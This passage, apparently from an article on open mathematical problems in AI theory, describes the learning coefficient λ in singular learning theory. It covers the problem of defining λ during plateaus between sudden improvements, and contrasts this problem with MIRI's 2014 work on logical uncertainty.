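Another problem on the list is closer to the one MIRI faced in 2014. Some simple networks learn in stages, with long periods of little progress between sudden improvements. For an ideal Bayesian learner, a number called the learning coefficient, λ, describes how plentiful the nearly optimal settings of a network are. After n examples, the learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n. The usual definition of λ for a particular setting works only where no small change would improve the network, which isn't the case between sudden improvements. Levine asks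 mathematicians to find the right definition for these periods, and then prove or refute that λ rises each time the error falls. They can test a candidate definition before they have a proof, by running an existing method for estimating λ on a small simulated network as it learns. The researchers who worked on logical uncertainty had no such experiment, and had to test their ideas against a list of desirable properties.
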